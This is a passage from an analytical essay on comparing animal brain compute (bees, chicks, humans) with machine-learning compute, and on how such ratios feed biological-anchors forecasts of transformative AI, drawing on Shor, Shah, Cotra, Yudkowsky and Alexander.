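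For the machines, the researchers built copies of the chambers in a video game engine. A simulated chick moved around each copy, turning and tilting its head, and recorded 80,000 pictures of 64 by 64 pixels at ten per second. The main transformer learned without labels to represent pictures taken within 300 milliseconds of each other as similar, since successive views usually show the same thing. The researchers then froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its features to tell the two objects apart.

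The transformers did as well as the chicks or better. Three sizes of network had similar scores, and only the smallest, with a single layer, did somewhat worse. Untrained networks did worst, and scores rose steadily as the number of training pictures went from 1,250 to 80,000. The larger networks didn't need more pictures than the smaller ones. A second kind of transformer, which learned by filling in hidden parts of a film, also matched the chicks. Pandey and colleagues report that earlier experiments found the same for convolutional networks.

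The experiences match less well at the last step. In the main test, the classifier learned from 11,000 labelled pictures that showed both objects from 11 of the 12 viewpoints. A chick had seen one object from one viewpoint, without any labels. With labels from only one viewpoint, the transformers still performed about as well as the chicks, and a version without labels scored above chance. The result is therefore solid for the features the networks learned, but less so for the whole task. The networks also learned from recordings in a fixed order, while a chick chooses where to look.

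The chicks probably had more images to learn from than the network did. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a newborn animal could learn from about 430,000 images on its first day, if it learns ten times a second and sleeps half the time. At that rate, it would have three million after a week, nearly 40 times the network's 80,000. But the network went through its images 100 times, for eight million views in total. In the formula above, the network had a smaller $E$ and a larger $p$ than the chick, but the study did not compare their compute.

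An eye that keeps moving thus gets a great deal of data from a single object in an empty room. This makes it less likely that animals need few examples because they have a much better way of learning. Chicks may still be born with knowledge of objects, since a network can learn from experience what a chick inherits. Built-in structure helped the machines. A convolutional network trained on the same pictures beat the main transformer by 7.3 per cent, which Pandey and colleagues think may be due to its assumptions about space. Engineers built those assumptions into the network, as evolution can build useful structure into a brain, and counts of training compute leave out the work of finding them.

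### What a lifetime corresponds to

There are three common ways to match an animal's history to a machine's. Jesse treats evolution as the brain's training. In reply, a commenter argued that a lifetime is the better match, because the genome is like the code that engineers write before training starts. For a person, this means multiplying Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s by a billion seconds (about 31 years), which gives 1e24 FLOP. Another reader pointed out that nobody's DNA contains Mandarin or English, and that children learn them in a few years. This argument is probably weaker for bees, which have only weeks to learn and so must start with more of what they need.

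Shor leans towards a third analogy, in which an animal's lifetime is like the work of a model that has finished training. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, can pick up a new task from examples in its prompt, the text it receives, without any change to its weights. On this view, evolution trained the bee and the maze is her prompt. (Her synapses do change as she learns, so the match is one of roles and not of mechanism.)

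Under the prompt analogy, the ratio varies greatly with the machine being compared to the bee. If each of the 80 visits took at most 30 seconds, the bee's whole brain used up to 3e13 FLOP on them. ResNet-12 needs only 6.3e9 FLOP to process five labelled examples and one new picture, but it starts with the rule that the bee had to discover. A general model that has to learn the rule from the rewards is a fairer comparison. Qwen2.5-VL-7B would use about 4.8e14 FLOP to process the 400 pictures from 80 visits, although nobody has tested whether it would learn the rule from them.

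| How the bee's history counts | Bee, FLOP | Machine, FLOP | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, with one choice on each side | 6.5e10 | 5.3e9 (ResNet-12, five pictures) | 12 |
| Lifetime as training | 3.4e16 | 3.6e15 (ResNet-12, shortest schedule) | 9 |
| Maze visits as a prompt, with a specialist | up to 3e13 | 6.3e9 (ResNet-12, six pictures) | up to 5,000 |
| Maze visits as a prompt, with a general model | up to 3e13 | 4.8e14 (Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 400 pictures) | up to 0.06 |
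| Evolution as training | 1e38 or more | 3.6e15 (ResNet-12, shortest schedule) | 3e22 or more |

One of Jesse's critics complained that anyone who keeps changing the viewpoint will eventually find one that reverses the order, and this table offers several viewpoints. Deciding first what one wants to know guards against this. Someone who wants to know how much compute it takes to make a new system capable, once its design exists, should compare a lifetime with a training run. That comparison leaves out the search for a good design on both sides. Including the search on the machine's side alone would change the result. Another commenter estimates that the total compute of such research is around 10 to 100 times that of the final training run. For ResNet-12, this would be 4e16 to 4e17 FLOP, which is more than the bee's lifetime compute.

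### Why evolution has no price for one task

The range for the bee's evolution comes from Jesse, who assumes social insects have existed for about 150 million years and estimates that their evolution took 1e38 to 1e44 FLOP. GPT-3's training took about 3e23. Jesse concludes that evolution is 15 to 22 powers of ten less efficient than the way engineers train networks, though these figures give 14.5 to 20.5. The bee and GPT-3 are also a loose match, since they have no task in common. Jesse chose the bee because its brain supposedly uses about as much compute as GPT-3, at 1e12 FLOP/s, which is nearly 80 times the estimate used here.

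At 1.3e10 FLOP/s per brain, Jesse's range corresponds to between 2 trillion and 2 quintillion insects alive at any time. The upper end is hard to believe. Cotra's figure for the evolution of all animals with neurons, one of the anchors in her forecast, is 1e41 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, derive upper limits below that from the energy the Earth receives from the Sun. The total would be 6e40 FLOP if living things had turned all of that energy into computation as efficiently as a human brain does, and 2e40 FLOP at the efficiency of a whole human body.

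But even with a better total, we would not know how much of it to assign to sorting pictures. Selection acted on whole colonies rather than on each ability separately, and a colony whose workers recognised flowers perfectly but couldn't find the way home would have died out. If bees had never needed to tell flowers apart, 150 million years of insects would still have lived and died, so the extra compute for that ability is close to zero. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to evolve a picture-sorter and nothing else. Accountants would use these two amounts as the lower and upper limits on the ability's share, but here they are too far apart to help. Dividing the total equally among 50 tasks doesn't help either, since a fiftieth of 1e38 is still 6e20 times the program's training compute.

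Evolution's compute is also shared among animals. The total is the sum of the computation done by every insect brain that ever lived, so an equal share for each insect is one average lifetime of compute. Assigning the bee that share would only double her 3.4e16 FLOP and raise the ratio from 9 to about 19. This is no less arbitrary than assigning her the whole total, which raises the ratio to 3e22.

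The program didn't start from nothing either. People designed its network, took its photographs and sorted them into categories. Another of Jesse's readers would count the brains of computer scientists as part of a model's evolution. If the bee's total includes evolution because it produced her brain, the program's total should include it too, because evolution also produced the brains of the people who did this work.

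## From a ratio for one task to a forecast for general AI

Shor calculated the bee ratio in order to predict $C$, the running compute of a transformative model, by dividing the human brain's compute by the ratio:

$$C = \frac{B_{human}}{R}$$

The prediction depends on three premises. The first, and the only one based on an experiment, is that a machine can match a bee at sorting pictures with $R$ times less compute. The second is that machines have the same advantage on other tasks and over a brain with a hundred thousand times as many neurons. The third is that a transformative model has to do roughly what a human brain does, so the human brain's compute is the right number to divide by $R$.

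### Shor's forecast

With an $R$ of 1,000 and Carlsmith's range for the human brain, guicost's post gives an estimate of 1e10 to 1e14 FLOP/s. Cotra's central estimate was 1e16. When Shor put the lower figure into Cotra's forecasting model and kept Cotra's best guesses for everything else, the median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2035. Shor called the calculation very naive and advised readers to move only to 2045.

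Cotra assumed that a machine would need ten times the brain's compute, while Shor assumed it would need a thousandth. The middle of Shor's range, 1e12, is therefore 10,000 times below Cotra's figure. The 15 years come from this whole factor of 10,000, not just from the thousandfold reduction relative to the brain.

Shor also took the result as mild support for biological anchors, because a gap much larger than a thousandfold would have made such comparisons suspect. But one task is a weak test of the approach, since other comparisons give very different ratios. The table assumes the human brain's compute is 1e15 FLOP/s and divides it by several of these ratios.

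| Comparison | Compute ratio | Predicted transformative model, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person and computer, adding two numbers | 1e15 | 1 |
| Mouse and the winning agent in the virtual field | 19,000 | 5e10 |
| Bee and picture-sorter, as published | 1,000 | 1e12 |
| Bee's whole brain and the four-layer network | 460 | 2e12 |
| Human language areas and a model with 7 billion parameters | 90 | 1e13 |
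| Human language areas and PaLM | 1.2 | 8e14 |
| Bee's whole brain and Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.01 | 1e17 |

The first row comes from the same division, but it is implausible as a forecast. The ratio $R$ tends to fall as machines handle a wider range of tasks, so the second premise is false as stated. The premise also fails if the brain is larger and the task stays the same. The agent that used 19,000 times less compute than a mouse brain would use 27 million times less than the brain of a person playing the same game. At best, $R$ might be fairly stable among general systems doing a wide range of tasks, and an image classifier is poor evidence about those systems.

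### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah objected that the bee could do a wider range of tasks than the program. He agreed that a transformative model could also save compute by being narrower than a person. But he expected transformative work to require a fairly broad understanding of the world, so the saving would be much smaller than for an image classifier. In the comments on guicost's post, he roughly guessed a correction factor of about 50, which leaves a transformative model needing a twentieth of the compute of a human brain.

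With breadth corrections on both sides, the prediction becomes

$$C = \frac{B_{human}}{R} \times \frac{K_{bee}}{K_{human}}$$

where $K_{bee}$ is the correction between a bee and a picture-sorter, and $K_{human}$ is the correction between a person and a transformative model. Shah's 50 is the second fraction. If the model needs everything a human brain does, $K_{human}$ is 1 and $K_{bee}$ is 50, which is how the earlier calculations in this reference used his number. If it could manage with half a brain's compute, the same 50 would imply a $K_{bee}$ of 100. And if the bee exceeds the picture-sorter by as much as a person exceeds the model, the corrections cancel and Shor's thousand survives.

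Shah's factor of 20, which is 1,000 divided by 50, puts the transformative model at 5e13 FLOP/s, or anywhere from 5e11 to 5e15 over Carlsmith's range. The ratio of 21 for the larger picture-sorting network is close to 20 only by coincidence. It is a different quantity that does not correct for breadth.

In his newsletter, Shah called the figure of 20 a wild guess and thought it would bring the median date to about 2045, before allowing for doubts about the study as a whole. Shor reached the same date by keeping the ratio and discounting it for uncertainty, whereas Shah changed the ratio.

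### Cotra's kidneys and leaves

In a comment reproduced in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph reports that Cotra also judged machine learning to be about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one. That is a factor of about 300, with a range from 30 to 3,000. This gap is larger than the tenfold allowance in her central model size. Both estimates treat machines as less efficient than brains, the opposite of what the bee ratio suggests.

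Her reference points included how much worse a dialysis machine is than a kidney, how much better a solar panel is than a leaf, and how much computing a V100 chip does per watt. The chip comparison is the most relevant. On Carlsmith's figures, a brain does about 150 times more computing per joule than a V100, or 2.2 orders of magnitude. But a forecast of FLOP/s depends on how many operations a program requires, which can't be inferred from the energy each operation uses.

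Schneider-Joseph's own criticism is that most of these reference points have little to do with the algorithms of 2020, and would have given much the same estimate in 2000 or 2040. The rest of Cotra's method assumes that algorithms keep improving, so the same estimate can be right in only one of those years. Even at her rate of about 30 per cent a year, twenty years of progress reduce the compute needed by a factor of 190, well outside her margin of one order of magnitude.

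Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked his readers whether everyone had missed this point. It seems right, and it favours the bee study, whose ratio was measured with programs from a known period, the late 2010s. That ratio becomes outdated as algorithms improve, but anyone who recalculates it with a 2026 program and then adds the algorithmic progress since 2020 counts the same progress twice.

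### Yudkowsky's objection to all such anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, thinks better measurements would not help. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he points out that a brain runs on 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that general AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy too differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that forecasting general AI from the brain's computation only looks more reasonable because we know less about how each one computes.

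One answer is that operations are more closely related to the task than watts are. If careful comparisons on many tasks kept giving similar ratios, the exchange rate would be real and his analogy would fail. The ratios in the table above differ by several orders of magnitude, even excluding the addition problem. Some of that variation comes from mismatched tasks and performance, so it doesn't settle the matter, but the evidence so far supports his analogy.

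Yudkowsky says the arrival date of general AI depends on three things: how much hardware people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much hardware a mind needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but the other two are unknown, and not knowing either one is enough to ruin the forecast. A ratio between the compute of an AI system and a bee brain gives one value of the third, for one small task in one year.

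Yudkowsky is confident that a machine could need less compute than a brain. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so a brain can fit only about 100 sequential steps into an act of perception, whereas a chip can perform a billion sequential steps in a second. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is not generally true. Exact hardware can also imitate noisy hardware more easily than noisy hardware can imitate exact hardware. So Yudkowsky and Shor agree that $R$ should be above 1 for a well-designed general AI, but Yudkowsky denies that anyone can infer from this when engineers will know the design.

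Yudkowsky describes an earlier forecast that failed. In 1988, Moravec expected machines with about 1e13 operations per second, his estimate for a brain at the time, by around 2010. They arrived in 2008, but without strong AI. Moravec's estimate was too low because he counted the compute to run a mind but not the compute to train one. Yudkowsky expects Cotra to make the opposite error. He argues that knowledge mostly accumulates, so an estimate based on the known method that needs the least compute today will predictably be too high.

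Yudkowsky also tested Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress against the past. Cotra assumed that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a task every two or three years. At that rate, engineers with only 2006 methods should have been able to build a professional-level Go program using 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the program that beat top players in 2016. Yudkowsky found that unbelievable. At a threefold improvement per year, the rate in the review discussed below, ten years of progress would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 59,000, so he was probably right that Cotra's rate was too low. His argument depends more on whether any amount of compute would have been enough with 2006 methods.

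Defenders of biological anchors use them to bound AI timelines rather than to predict an exact date. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with critics about most of the method's weaknesses but still finds it useful. Epoch AI argues in its guide to Cotra's work that training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force path, so the date when someone can afford it is a soft upper bound on when transformative AI will arrive by any path. A bee ratio could lower that bound, but only if AI's compute advantage on the bee's task carries over to general work.

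### Where the forecast went wrong

Alexander's 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds the error in the model's forecast of effective compute, which has nothing to do with animals. Effective compute is the physical compute available for training multiplied by the improvement in algorithms. The review draws on a report card that John Crox wrote for Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model, using data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year, but it grew 10.7 times a year. Physical compute grew 3.6 times a year (the repeated number is a coincidence), and algorithms became 3.0 times more efficient each year.

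The earlier models assumed that algorithms would improve by a factor of only about 1.3 a year. On a logarithmic scale, this underestimate accounts for about three quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7. The rest comes mostly from longer training runs, which those models left out. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, it gave 2030 as the date for general AI. Cotra's own forecast, according to *Biological Anchors*, gave transformative AI only a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2031.

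Cotra's mistake in setting her rate is a warning for anyone using the bee ratio. She relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, in which the training compute needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. She then slowed the rate to a halving every two or three years, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at a transformative task. The reason was sensible, but the change made her estimate less accurate. Alexander explains that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while work at the frontier had many. The rate from one image task was therefore a bad guide to general AI, and to correct for the task's narrowness she needed to raise the rate instead of lowering it. Shah's correction concerns a different quantity and is better argued, but it is a guess of the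 same kind.

As an alternative to Alexander's explanation, a commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure may have set the final date, and that Cotra would have adjusted some other value if a better rate of progress had made the date look absurdly early. Alexander replied that Cotra's was the only study of its sort at the time, and that even rounding its rate up would have given too late a date. The commenter answered that Cotra had later shortened her forecast through about five other changes, so there had been room to adjust. Neither can prove much about motives, but the exchange shows that a model with this many uncertain inputs can support more than one date.

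No transformative model existed when Alexander wrote, so "twenty years too late" compares Cotra's date with later expectations and measured growth, which could also be wrong. He credits her with expecting smooth, measurable progress. The new paradigm Yudkowsky thought likely had not appeared by early 2026, but Alexander accepts his argument that transformative AI would arrive before 2050 because either existing methods would succeed quickly or researchers would find others.

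### Turning a ratio into years

If a model needs $F$ times less effective compute, and effective compute grows $g$ times a year, developers can afford the model sooner by

$$\frac{\log F}{\log g}$$

years. A factor of 1,000 is worth 5.4 years when $g$ is 3.6 and 2.9 years when it is 10.7. For Shah's factor of 20, the figures are 2.3 and 1.3.

This assumes that training compute falls in proportion to the model's running compute. In Cotra's method it falls faster. For her most heavily weighted anchors, Epoch AI describes training compute as something like

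$$T = F_s \times H \times D$$

$F_s$ is the FLOP the model uses per subjective second, the time in which it processes as much as a person does in one second (three or four words, for a language model). $H$, the effective horizon, is the number of subjective seconds it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. $D$ is the number of such trials training requires, and it rises with the number of parameters. A smaller model therefore needs less compute per trial and fewer trials.

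Suppose that $D$ grows as the 0.8 power of the number of parameters, and that the number of parameters is proportional to $F_s$. Training compute is then proportional to $F_s^{1.8}$, so every figure in years becomes 1.8 times as large. If $D$ grew as the power of 1 instead, which the Chinchilla study supports, the figures in the last two columns below would be about a ninth larger. All the figures in the table are this reference's own.

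| Reduction in running compute | Years at 3.6x | Years at 10.7x | Years at 3.6x, with less data | Years at 10.7x, with less data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (Shah, relative to the brain) | 2.3 | 1.3 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| 200 (Shah, relative to Cotra's 1e16) | 4.1 | 2.2 | 7.4 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 (Shor, relative to the brain) | 5.4 | 2.9 | 9.7 | 5.2 |
| 10,000 (Shor, relative to Cotra's 1e16) | 7.2 | 3.9 | 12.9 | 7.0 |

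Shor's 15 years can be compared with the 12.9 in the last row, which uses the growth Cotra expected, though the two shouldn't match exactly. Cotra expected slower growth after 2025, about 2.5 times a year from her assumptions about prices, algorithms and spending, and at that rate the factor equals 18 years of growth. However, the factor would shift her forecast by less than that, because 15 per cent of her weight is on the lifetime and evolution anchors, which don't depend on the model's size, and another 10 per cent is on the chance that every anchor is too low.

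The faster effective compute grows, the less any such ratio affects the forecast. Alexander puts the gap between the AI of 2020 and general AI at about twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute. Closing that gap takes 21.6 years if effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year and 11.7 years if it grows by a factor of 10.7, so correcting the growth rate moves the date by about ten years. At the faster rate, Shah's whole disagreement with Shor moves it by three years.

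The same figures allow a crude test of the ratios. Starting from 2020 at the measured rate, Cotra's model size gives a date of about 2032. Shah's reduction of 200, with its saving in data, removes about four of the twelve orders of magnitude and gives about 2028. Shor's reduction of 10,000 removes seven and gives about 2025, which has passed without a transformative model. The test is weak, because one order of magnitude either way shifts these dates by only a year and the dates are closer to medians than to deadlines. It counts somewhat against the naive ratio of a thousand, but not yet against the ratio of 20.

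Growth may slow, and the ratios would then again correspond to more years of progress. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. A company's computing power can't grow faster than the total supply forever. According to Epoch AI, better techniques and data cut the compute needed to develop a given model by a factor of three each year. If physical compute stopped growing and this were the only source of progress, a factor of 1,000 would correspond to 6.3 years, or 11.3 years with the saving in data included.

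All this assumes a value for the horizon $H$, which Cotra considered the largest uncertainty, and the bee experiment provides no evidence about which value is right. In her report, the horizon ranges from one subjective second to a billion. Her central estimate for training compute rises from 1e32 FLOP with short horizons to 3e34 with medium ones and 1e37 with long ones, so each step up in horizon requires about 300 times more compute. One such step would cancel the reduction from Shah's factor of 20, which lowers training compute by a factor of about 220 once the reduction in data is included.

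### Do general models support Shah's premise?

Shah's guess assumes that transformative work needs much more breadth than sorting pictures but less than a human has. The general models of 2026 are a partial test of this assumption. They work across a huge range of subjects in text and code, but are far less skilled at controlling a body.

AI systems can do mathematics and write programs and essays without being able to walk or catch a ball, so these tasks evidently don't require bodily skill. This supports the second half of the premise. Cotra worried that a transformative model might need separate advances in vision, language and motor control, and a developer who can skip motor control has less to do.

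The compute saved by leaving out some of the brain's functions depends on which ones a transformative model can do without. The cerebellum, which does much of the fine control of movement, has 80 per cent of the brain's neurons, but most of them have few synapses. At the middle of Carlsmith's ranges, it would account for about 40 per cent of the brain's compute, so leaving it out would reduce the total by a factor of only 1.7. If a transformative model needed no more than the human language areas, the factor would be nearer 290. With $K_{bee}$ at 50, Shah's 20 would become 33 without the cerebellum and about 5,700 with only the language areas. "Less breadth than a human" covers both cases, but the second seems far too generous, since people use more than their language areas to write a program or plan an experiment.

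The general models also complicate the premise, because they aren't simply narrower than people. No person knows as many languages or has read as widely. The multilingual experiments suggest that breadth within text takes little extra compute, since a model for fifty languages needs to be only about three or four times the size of a model for one. Giving up such breadth would then reduce compute only slightly, which favours Shah's view that a transformative model can't gain nearly as much from narrowness as a picture-sorter does.

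Model size provides a more direct check on the forecasts. At two FLOP per parameter for each token and a person's reading speed of five or six tokens a second, the 1e12 FLOP/s in the middle of Shor's range would run a model of about 90 billion parameters. Shah's 5e13 would run one of 4.5 trillion, and Cotra's 1e16 one of 900 trillion. PaLM, released in 2022, had 540 billion parameters, so at that speed it used six times the compute of Shor's central forecast. It could handle a broad range of text tasks but did not transform the economy. Better training might have made a model of that size far more capable, so PaLM doesn't refute Shor's figure, though it evidently lacked something besides running compute.

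Reading speed may also be the wrong speed to use. Alexander notes a jump in the length of tasks that models could complete around 2024, when developers began letting them use more compute on each answer. A model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it replies can use far more FLOP without having more parameters. This weakens the link between running compute and training compute, which half of the table of years depends on.

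The length of tasks may matter as much as their variety. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimated that models and people performed equally well on tasks of around six hours, and that people did better on longer ones. He expected the task length at which models match people to keep doubling about every five months. If AI systems mainly lack persistence on long projects, a correction for breadth addresses the wrong shortfall, and Cotra's horizon deserves more attention than the bee comparison.

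AI's weakness in bodily skill may also count against the anchors. Yudkowsky remarked that if matching a brain's compute were nearly enough to match its abilities, supercomputers should already have equalled the vision and agility of a spider. General models now run on far more compute than a bee's brain and still can't do most of what a bee does with its body. Developers have put much less effort into flight and foraging than into text, which may explain some of this. But until a machine has a bee's range of abilities and runs on a known amount of compute, $K_{bee}$ and the 20 that Shah derived from it remain guesses.
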